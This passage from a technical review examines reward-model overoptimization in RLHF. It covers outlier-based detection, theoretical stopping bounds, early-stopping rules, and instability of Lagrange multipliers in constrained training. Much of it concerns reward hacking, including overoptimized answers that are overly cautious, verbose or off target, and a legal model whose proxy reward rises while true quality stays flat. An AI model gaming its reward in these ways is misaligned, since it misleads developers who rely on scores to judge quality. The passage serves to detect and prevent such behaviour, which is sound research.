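If the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the researchers can calculate the probability of an answer at least as unusual as the one observed. They count an answer as an outlier if that probability is below 1%. They use the share of outliers, which should be about 1% before training, as a warning sign.

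Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as overoptimized if they were too cautious, off target, wordy or repetitive. These answers consistently appeared as outliers, while the other answers stayed close to those of the starting model. The share of outliers was low early in training and then rose abruptly, and the researchers used this share to decide when to stop training.

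This is good evidence that the signal detects familiar kinds of overoptimization. It is weaker evidence for unfamiliar kinds, since GPT-4 was used to identify known patterns. An answer can also be unusual because it is much better than anything the starting model produced. The signal depends on InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation didn't reliably match the overoptimized answers.

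A developer could set a threshold on either signal. The share of outliers is an average of yes-or-no scores, so a Lagrange multiplier could be used to cap it at, say, 5%. Miao and colleagues instead penalize the distance D with a fixed weight. They compared the resulting Llama2-7B model with one trained using InfoRM and a KL penalty. GPT-4 preferred the distance-penalized model on 57.0% of helpfulness prompts and the KL-penalized model on 13.0%. The split on harmlessness prompts was closer, at 30.0% to 24.2%.

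### Can theory predict where to stop?

Whether quality ever falls depends on the kind of error a reward model makes. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, however high the score. The reward model exaggerates the gains, but there is no onset. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) covers the case where large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The highest scores then come mostly from errors, and further optimization becomes useless or harmful. The location of the onset therefore depends on badly overrated answers, which are rare in a sample of ordinary answers.

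*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that strong enough optimization of a flawed reward leads to catastrophe. It also proves that, for any amount of information about the true goal, some flawed reward helps if optimization is limited enough. These results support the idea of a stopping point but don't locate it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a more specific rule, which is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They model the true quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL budget and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

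$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Beyond a budget of log(1 + 2pM), more optimization can't raise this bound, because the data contain too little information. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which the gain keeps growing until K is about log(p√(2M)). With 300,000 comparisons, the useful budget therefore ends between 6.7 and 13.3 if p is 1, and between 2.0 and 8.7 if p is 0.01. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule gives a range too wide to set a target.

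The theory also doesn't predict a decline. In the researchers' construction, the reward model's score is the expected true quality given the data, so optimizing it harder eventually stops raising average quality but never lowers it.

Their experiments used a ground-truth model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true gain that best-of-n reached with each reward model. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain, log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained 80.3%. This is strong evidence that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. But the fits describe the height of the peak, not its location, and the researchers needed the ground-truth model to find each peak. They left training a language model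 against the reward to future work.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, provide a guarantee that a developer could check during training. Let r be the correlation between score and true quality on the reference policy's answers, and m the rise in the average score, in standard deviations. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. The true improvement, also in standard deviations, is then at least

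$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

This is positive as long as χ² is below m²/(1 − r²). The condition is useful because a developer can estimate r before training by having people rate some of the reference policy's answers.

However, the guarantee holds only up to a small KL divergence. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and training produces the ideal reweighted policy, so that χ² = exp(m²) − 1 and the KL divergence is m²/2. With a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee ends at a KL divergence of about 0.9, roughly that of best-of-6. Even with a correlation of 0.95, it ends at about 1.8. The bound covers the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, so most developers could safely go further, but they can't use the bound to work out how much further.

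### How far the onset moves

The most encouraging evidence for reusing a proxy point is Gao and colleagues' finding that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, trained with the same reward model, peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this holds generally, one measurement could work for many language models. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that different language models did best with different reward models, and that a more accurate reward model could produce worse results within a fixed amount of training. One reason is that language models learn slowly from a reward model that gives similar scores to most answers. The number of steps to the peak should therefore vary across language models, even if the score at the peak doesn't.

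The onset depends on the prompts. Miao and colleagues found that harmlessness prompts led to overoptimization more readily than helpfulness prompts. With InfoRM, overoptimization disappeared on the helpfulness datasets, but some decline remained late in training on a harmlessness dataset. A proxy point measured on a mixture of both kinds of prompts is therefore an average, and changing the mixture would probably move it.

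On a single prompt, the true score can rise and fall more than once as the number of sampled answers, n, grows. Gao and colleagues asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water, and selected the highest-scoring of n answers. As n grew, the score used for selection never fell, but the selected answer's true score rose, fell and then rose again. The answer selected from 10 was "A sponge", with a true score of 0.48. The one selected from 100 described a tornado and had a true score of −0.34, and the one selected from 30,000 described a pothole and had a true score of 0.55.

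*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that average true reward changes direction at most once as n increases in best-of-n selection. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, relies on this to find the peak after a single calibration on answers whose true reward is known. The paper states the theorem for any bounded true reward, but some bounded rewards violate it. Suppose an answer is good if its reward-model score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-3 then gives a good answer 61% of the time, best-of-45 about 5% and best-of-1,000 about 63%. The theorem holds for best-of-n if true quality rises and then falls only once as the reward-model score increases. That is plausible as an average over many prompts, but a search that stops at the first decline could miss a better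 point.

Optimizing some rewards never improves true reward, so there is no useful peak to locate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers. That reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while true reward stayed around zero. The right response is to replace the reward, because no target for it would have improved the answers.

The largest gap in this evidence is how far the peak moves when only the seed changes, which neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues report. Some movement seems likely because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differing only in their seeds often chose different answers as the best of 16. If the peak moves a lot, a developer would have to measure it for every copy of a reward model. Small shifts would be harmless because the curve is flat near the peak.

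### Proxy points or early stopping?

With a single reward, measuring a proxy point has little advantage over early stopping. To find the peak, a developer trains past it and evaluates the model along the way, so they can keep the model that run produced at the peak. Training again with a constraint might reach the same score with a smaller KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't improve true reward at a given KL divergence.

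*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) proposes a simple stopping rule for companies that run many training jobs. The rule evaluates each model at regular intervals, stops an RLHF run after two consecutive declines and keeps the best version. In simulations, it caught 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing. It wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping every RLHF run halfway would have ended 64.5% of the healthy ones, and a rule based on training loss caught only 38.3% of the overoptimizing runs.

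These figures depend heavily on the simulation, in which Zhang and colleagues assumed that 60% of RLHF runs peak between 55% and 75% of the way through training and that the rest keep improving. Real evaluations could be noisier and real peaks less clear. Still, the rule's delay does little harm to quality. With evaluations every 15% of training, a run that peaks at 60% stops at 90%, which wastes computing time, but the developer still has the model from 60%.

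The argument for using proxy points therefore depends on training with several rewards, which may reach their best values at different times. But measuring the points also takes the most work in this setting. The polynomial that Moskovitz and colleagues fitted to two rewards has 66 coefficients, and one of the same degree for three rewards would have 286. Their single-run search doesn't require fitting a polynomial, but it still requires ground-truth evaluations.

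A direct comparison could settle the matter. Researchers would train several helpfulness and harmlessness reward models that differ only in their seeds, and locate the joint proxy points for each pair. They would then compare four approaches over several training runs:

- constrained PPO with proxy points measured for that pair of reward models
- constrained PPO with proxy points carried over from another pair, after correcting for offset and scale
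- PPO with a weighted sum of the rewards, keeping the best model found by periodic evaluation
- PPO with a cap on outliers or unsupported tokens and no proxy points

Each approach should get the same total budget for training and ground-truth evaluation, and finding proxy points or tuning weights should count toward it. People who took no part in the tuning should judge the final models. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with a single reward, where constraints should have little or no advantage.

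Proxy points are worth measuring if the first approach beats the third by more than the variation between seeds, and does so only with several rewards. If the second approach does as well as the first, developers can reuse the measured points. If the fourth does as well as either, developers can avoid most of the ground-truth evaluation. On present evidence, early stopping is the better choice for a single reward, but it is not yet clear which choice is better for several.

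## Does training settle at the chosen limit?

Training may not settle even at a well-chosen limit, because λ and the language model's policy keep changing in response to each other. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost reaches the limit. The policy responds with a delay and keeps getting safer, which pushes the cost below the limit. λ then falls for too long, and the cost climbs back. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as difficult to tune, because the policy breaks the constraint if λ reacts too slowly and becomes overly cautious if λ reacts too aggressively.

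### Why the two can circle the solution

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which one player raises the product xy and the other lowers it. Here x stands for the policy's deviation from the solution and y for λ's. With step size α, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha x_t$$

Squaring and adding shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + α² at every step. With α = 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, or about 1.64 over 100 steps. The pair spirals outward, circling the solution about once every 63 steps. A smaller α slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

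Averaging x over training brings it much closer to zero. Each update subtracts αx from y, so the average of x over T steps is (y₀ − y_T)/(αT). Suppose the starting distance is 1 and the developer uses smaller steps for longer runs, with α = 1/√T. The final distance is then about 1.65 regardless of run length, but the average of x is at most about 0.27 for a run of 100 steps and 0.027 for a run of 10,000.

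A developer deploys the final model, but Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their training method guarantees only the average over training. That average corresponds to a system that stores every snapshot from training and picks one at random for each prompt. If half the snapshots have an average cost of 1 and half have −1, that system meets a limit of 0, but the final model might have an average cost of 1. For neural networks, Moskovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 result in which the bound on the average violation shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates.

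### How the KL penalty damps the swings

The game leaves out the KL penalty, which gives the policy a best point for every λ and so pulls it toward a definite place. The two-answer example, again with β at 1, can illustrate the effect. Let z be the log-odds of the harmful answer A, whose best value for a given λ is 2 − 2λ. Assume that z moves toward that value at rate k, and that λ moves at rate η times the violation:

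$$\frac{dz}{dt} = k\,(2 - 2\lambda - z), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta\,(2p - 1 - \tau)$$

where p = σ(z) is the probability of A. Close to the solution, a small deviation u in z follows

$$\frac{d^2u}{dt^2} + k\frac{du}{dt} + 4k\eta\, p(1-p)\, u = 0$$

This is the equation of a spring with friction. The friction eventually stops any movement, but the policy swings back and forth on the way if

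$$\eta > \frac{k}{16\,p(1-p)}$$

| Cost limit τ | Probability of A at the solution | Swings begin when η exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25k |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33k |
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 1.3k |
| −0.98 | 0.01 | 6.3k |

Training oscillates most readily when the limit is intermediate, because a small change in λ then shifts a lot of probability from one answer to the other. When the limit is near either extreme, λ has little effect, and the usual problem is slow convergence. With a small η, for example, the policy approaches a limit of −0.9 about a fifth as fast as a limit of 0.

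Moskovitz and colleagues report the same pattern. They warn that scores and multipliers can oscillate wildly when a reward has an intermediate threshold, and they show this happening in a run of All-PPO, the method that caps both rewards. Their intent score is 0 or 1 for each answer, with a target average of 0.48. If the chance of a match is similar on every prompt, the score's variance at that target, p(1 − p), is 0.2496, just below the maximum of 0.25.

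They add that averaging can hide the problem. If five runs swing equally widely but at unrelated times, their average typically swings about 45% as widely. All-PPO's average over five seeds stayed below the intent target, but the plot of the single run covers scores from 0.25 to 0.65. It isn't clear which version oscillated, because the plot's label shows the multipliers passing through a tanh, while the table of settings lists a sigmoid for All-PPO.

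All-PPO's objective works against its constraints, which could explain its instability. But in their 2025 work on behavior-supported regularization, Dai and colleagues found that ξ-PPO, the exact-target version, was also unstable. They call the instability "inherent to the Lagrangian approach".

### How fast λ can safely move

The spring's friction always wins because the equations describe continuous change. Actual training moves in steps, and then the swings can grow. Let S be the amount by which the average cost eventually falls when λ rises by 1. In the exact theory, S is the variance of the cost among answers to the same prompt, divided by β. If each update of the policy and λ uses the other's previous value, the same calculation in steps gives two conditions:

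$$\text{swings occur if } \eta S > k/4, \qquad \text{swings grow if } \eta S > 1$$

A weaker KL penalty raises S, so the same η becomes riskier.

The second condition explains why the ordinary method diverged in a test by Li and colleagues. The test used one prompt with two answers, a β of 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and λ. At the solution, the policy gives the less safe answer 30% of the time, so S is 0.3 × 0.7/0.05 = 4.2 and ηS is about 2.5. By this calculation, the method would have settled with a step size for λ below about 0.24.

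Updating the policy first, then updating λ based on the new policy instead of the previous one, would also have helped. The swings in this test would then shrink by about 1.5% a step. In language model training, this order requires a fresh batch of answers for every update of λ.

The same rule gives a rough idea of how stable Safe RLHF was. Dai and colleagues started the first round with λ at 1 and a step size of 0.01. Huang and colleagues used Safe RLHF's reward and cost models in their calibration and predicted that the average cost would fall by 0.77 as λ rose from 0.90 to 1.13. This puts S at about 3.3 and ηS at about 0.03, far below the point where swings grow. Swings would still occur if each policy update closed less than about 13% of the remaining gap, which is likely with PPO's small steps, so the first round probably had mild swings that died out.

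Dai and colleagues plot λ and a moving average of the cost for that round, and say that λ shrank once the model met the constraint. The plot is limited evidence that the cost was steady, because a moving average smooths out swings shorter than its window.

### Changes to the update rule

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ and multiplies each step by λ itself, so a small violation changes λ by about αλ² times the violation, where α is the step size. For the same violation, the change is nine times as large at λ = 3 as at λ = 1, and less than a tenth as large at λ = 0.3. The same α can cause swings when λ is high and leave λ slow to recover after it has dropped near zero. In the second and third rounds, α was 0.04, four times its value in the first, so the same violation at the same λ changed λ four times as much.

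Dai and colleagues also divide the policy update by 1 + λ. This gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so a high λ can't cause huge policy updates. They don't divide the separate loss for imitating instruction data, so imitation counts for more relative to helpfulness as λ rises.

The moving average of the cost reduces noise. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 64 answers is typically off by about 1.25, and λ would otherwise react to that error. However, a moving average also reports changes late. Suppose that it forgets old values at rate m in the continuous version of the two-answer example. The swings then grow if

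$$\eta > \frac{k+m}{4\,p(1-p)}$$

Without the moving average, they never grow in that version. A longer average makes m smaller, so it removes more noise, but λ can't change as fast.

Momentum has a similar drawback because it makes the optimizer continue partly in the direction of its earlier steps. With a momentum of 0.9, λ keeps rising after a violation ends, by as much as nine more updates would have added. With 0.1, the excess is about a ninth of one update. Moskovitz and colleagues used 0.1 because higher values left the weights high for too long after the model had met a constraint. They also switched from measuring violations with the critic's predictions to using the rewards actually received, because the predictions were so inaccurate early in training that λ could move in the wrong direction.

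A more direct remedy, from control engineering, is to add a term to λ equal to K times the current violation, so that λ rises and falls as soon as the cost does. Ordinary updates only add up past violations, which engineers call integral control. In the two-answer example, the added term multiplies the friction by 1 + 4Kp(1 − p). With K = 1 and a limit of 0, the friction doubles, and η can be four times as large before swings begin.

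*Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) with bringing this idea to constrained reinforcement learning. Their proportional-integral-derivative (PID) method also includes a term for how fast the violation is changing. This term can give early warning of an overshoot, but it is the difference between two noisy averages, so it is noisier than either.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything that disturbs the cost as one unknown quantity, then estimates and cancels it. The paper shows that ordinary and PID updates have the form of special cases of its method, and reports less oscillation than with existing methods. Its tests used simulated environments, where measuring a cost usually takes much less computation than generating and scoring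 thousands of answers.

Another way to get the proportional term is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty of K/2 times the squared violation. The slope of that penalty is K times the violation, so the policy responds as if λ were higher by that amount. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to a network that produces a separate multiplier for every situation. The paper calls instability a widely recognized problem even with one multiplier, and finds it worse with such a network, partly because the network wrongly penalizes safe situations that resemble dangerous ones. An earlier augmented method, which worked with single multipliers, did little to stop the oscillation with the network and often hurt performance on the main task. A developer who used a network to supply multipliers for a separate limit on every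 prompt could expect similar problems.

### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues use an optimistic method, which moves each player according to a forecast of the other's next move. A simple forecast assumes that the latest change will continue. If g_t is the violation at step t, the update uses

$$2g_t - g_{t-1} = g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$$

If both players in the xy game use this method with α at 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.6 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times under the ordinary method.

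In their language model experiments, Li and colleagues apply the formula only to the logarithm of λ and update the policy with PPO. Over successive steps, the g_t terms add up to the usual sum of violations, and the differences g_t − g_{t−1} add up to the latest violation minus the first. The method is therefore a form of proportional-integral control with equal weight on both parts. It also amplifies noise. If the errors in successive batches are independent, the error in 2g_t − g_{t−1} is about 2.2 times that of a single batch.

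Li and colleagues prove that with the full method, the final policy, and not only the average, converges to the solution at a steady rate. For neural networks, they prove convergence to a region around the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability the policy assigns to any answer. That probability is tiny for text, where a 100-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ even if each token has a probability of one half. The region may therefore be too large for the guarantee to be of much use to a developer.

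The experiments started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and used Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models, with a cost limit of 0. Li and colleagues deliberately chose settings that would destabilize the ordinary method:

| Setting | Safe RLHF, first round | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's learning rate | 0.00000965 | 0.00005 |
| Critic's learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
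| Step size for λ | 0.01 | 0.5 |

With λ near 1 and S near 3.3, a step size of 0.5 gives ηS of about 1.7, so the rule predicts growing swings. The optimistic method met the limit and kept rewards competitive, while the ordinary method ended with a less safe model. The optimistic model also scored better on average for both helpfulness and safety in the final evaluation, although this used the same reward and cost models as training.

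The results show that the optimistic update tolerates large steps, but an ordinary update with a suitable step size might have met the limit just as well. A sweep of the step size for both methods, with several seeds at each value, would settle the question. It would also show how much time the optimistic method saves by letting λ move faster, which is its main attraction.

Moskovitz and colleagues suggest an earlier optimistic method, ReLOAD (2023), for the same reason, but leave its use with language models to future work. A developer can also avoid the problem by calculating λ in advance, as Huang and colleagues do, or by using a fixed penalty above the limit. Li and colleagues object that the calculation assumes a policy that a neural network may be unable to reach. They are right in principle, but most of Huang and colleagues' forecasts matched the models they trained. A sensible compromise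 would be to start from the calculated λ and let it adapt slowly, so that adaptation only has to correct a small error.

### When bounds on λ leave a limit unenforced

Capping λ keeps it from growing indefinitely, but the policy can't meet a limit that requires a λ above the cap. In Chittepu and colleagues' sweep, a cost limit of −4.5 required a λ of 17.4, so a cap of 10 would have left the limit unmet. This problem is easy to notice because λ stays at its cap.

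Some bounds are harder to see. Moskovitz and colleagues pass each multiplier through a sigmoid to get a weight w between 0 and 1. With N constraints, the objective gets whatever weight is left over from N, so the effective multiplier on the first constraint is

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{w_1}{N - \sum_i w_i}$$

With a single constraint this is w/(1 − w), which can be as large as necessary. With two constraints, if the policy easily meets the second, w₂ is close to 0 and λ₁ can't exceed 1. With five constraints, if the policy easily meets the other four, λ₁ can't exceed 0.25. In the two-answer example, a limit of −0.5 requires a λ of 1.55. Adding an unrelated constraint that the policy already meets would cap λ at 1, and the policy would give the harmful answer half the time instead of a quarter.

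Girgis and colleagues avoid this cap. Their weights, including the main reward's, are exponentials divided by their sum, so they add up to 1. The ratio of a constraint's weight to the main reward's has no upper limit, however many constraints there are.

Smooth bounds also slow λ down. For exact targets, Moskovitz and colleagues replace the sigmoid with tanh, which allows weights between −1 and 1. The training gradient includes the slope of tanh, which is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.01 at an input of 3. A weight near its bound therefore moves about a hundred times more slowly, and can stay there long after the policy has passed the target. In the 2025 experiments on behavior-supported regularization, the tanh slowed optimization noticeably because large batches left few training steps. Clipping instead lets λ move at full speed inside the allowed range and stops it at the edge. If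 training clips λ itself, λ can leave the edge as soon as the violation changes sign. However, large steps inside the range remain as destabilizing as before.

### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, each multiplier affects the other scores too. In the exact solution,

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c_i]}{\partial \lambda_j} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(c_i, c_j)\big]$$

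Suppose two costs each have a variance of 1 within prompts and a correlation of 0.9. Raising either multiplier lowers both costs, so the sum of the multipliers acts on a variance of 1.9, and swings begin at about half the η that a single constraint would allow. The difference between the multipliers acts on a variance of only 0.1. If λ moves slowly compared with the policy, the difference takes 19 times as long to settle as the sum. The average costs may therefore look steady while the multipliers still drift.

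When two costs have a correlation of −0.9, lowering one tends to raise the other. To lower both by the same small amount, each multiplier must increase about ten times as much as it would if the costs were uncorrelated. Such a strong conflict also makes it more likely that no policy can meet both limits.

Jointly infeasible limits can look like successful training. Take the incompatible pair from the two-answer example, a cost limit of 0 and a target of 1.5 for the average reward. Let λ₁ enforce the cost limit and λ₂ the reward target. The log-odds of A are then 2 + 2λ₂ − 2λ₁, which stay constant if both multipliers rise equally fast. With equal step sizes, this happens when

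$$2p - 1 = 1.5 - 2p, \qquad p = 0.625$$

The policy settles there and misses both thresholds by 0.25, while both multipliers rise indefinitely. If λ₂ has twice the step size of λ₁, p settles at 0.67 instead. The step sizes, which a developer may have chosen only for stability, then determine the tradeoff between helpfulness and harm. A plot of the average scores would look like convergence, so the developer needs to watch the multipliers as well.

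Normalization can also break the link between a multiplier and its effect. Girgis and colleagues study this in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops PPO's critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. With constraints, the obvious method is to combine the reward and costs using the current multipliers and then normalize the sum. Girgis and colleagues prove that the effective weight on each normalized component is then

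$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k\, \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that component in the group and σ_S is that of the combined score.

Within one group, dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the whole update and keeps the balance between reward and cost that the multipliers set. Across groups, it distorts that balance. Suppose eight answers earn the same reward and one of them breaks a rule. The combined score varies only because of the rule, so dividing by its standard deviation cancels λ, and the answer that breaks it gets a normalized penalty of 2.65 whether λ is 0.01 or 1. If all eight answers instead follow the rule but earn different rewards, the reward has its full effect even if its weight is nearly zero.

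Both effects fit the experiments. In a grid world, an agent earned a reward only for reaching a goal, and its rate of lava steps was limited to 1%. Normalizing the sum drove that rate to nearly zero early in training, even though the multipliers stayed small. In tests with fixed weights, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to cause this. In a driving task, the constraint on staying in the drivable area received nearly the highest possible weight, while the weight on the main reward approached zero. The model still missed its 99% target, and its progress along the route, which was part of the main reward, kept increasing.

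To fix this, Girgis and colleagues normalize the reward and each cost separately before combining them. In the driving task, compliance with the drivable area began to improve within about 1,000 steps. When collisions later became more common, the collision multiplier rose sharply in response. On ordinary test scenes, 92.8% of drives stayed in the area with separate normalization, compared with 88.7% when the researchers normalized the sum.

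Separate normalization has its own drawback because it changes the optimization problem. A violation counts for more when it is rare, with a normalized value of 2.65 if one answer in eight breaks the rule but 1 if four in eight do. λ is therefore no longer a fixed penalty per violation in units of reward, and a policy that meets every limit may not earn the highest reward possible within those limits. Girgis and colleagues accept that their method doesn't preserve the original objective and defend it by its results.

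Those results are strongest on the grade-school math problems. The table includes PPO with ordinary multipliers and a critic.

| Model size | Correct, normalizing the sum | Correct, normalizing separately | Correct, PPO with multipliers | Correct format, PPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% | 88.6% |
| 3B | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% | 75.9% |
| 7B | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% | 98.0% |

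Separate normalization gave more correct answers at every size. PPO with ordinary multipliers did about as well at 7B but far worse at 3B, where only 75.9% of its answers had the right format. So the same update rule can work well with one model and badly with another from the same family. It isn't possible to tell from the final scores alone whether the 3B run was oscillating, had stalled or simply needed more training.
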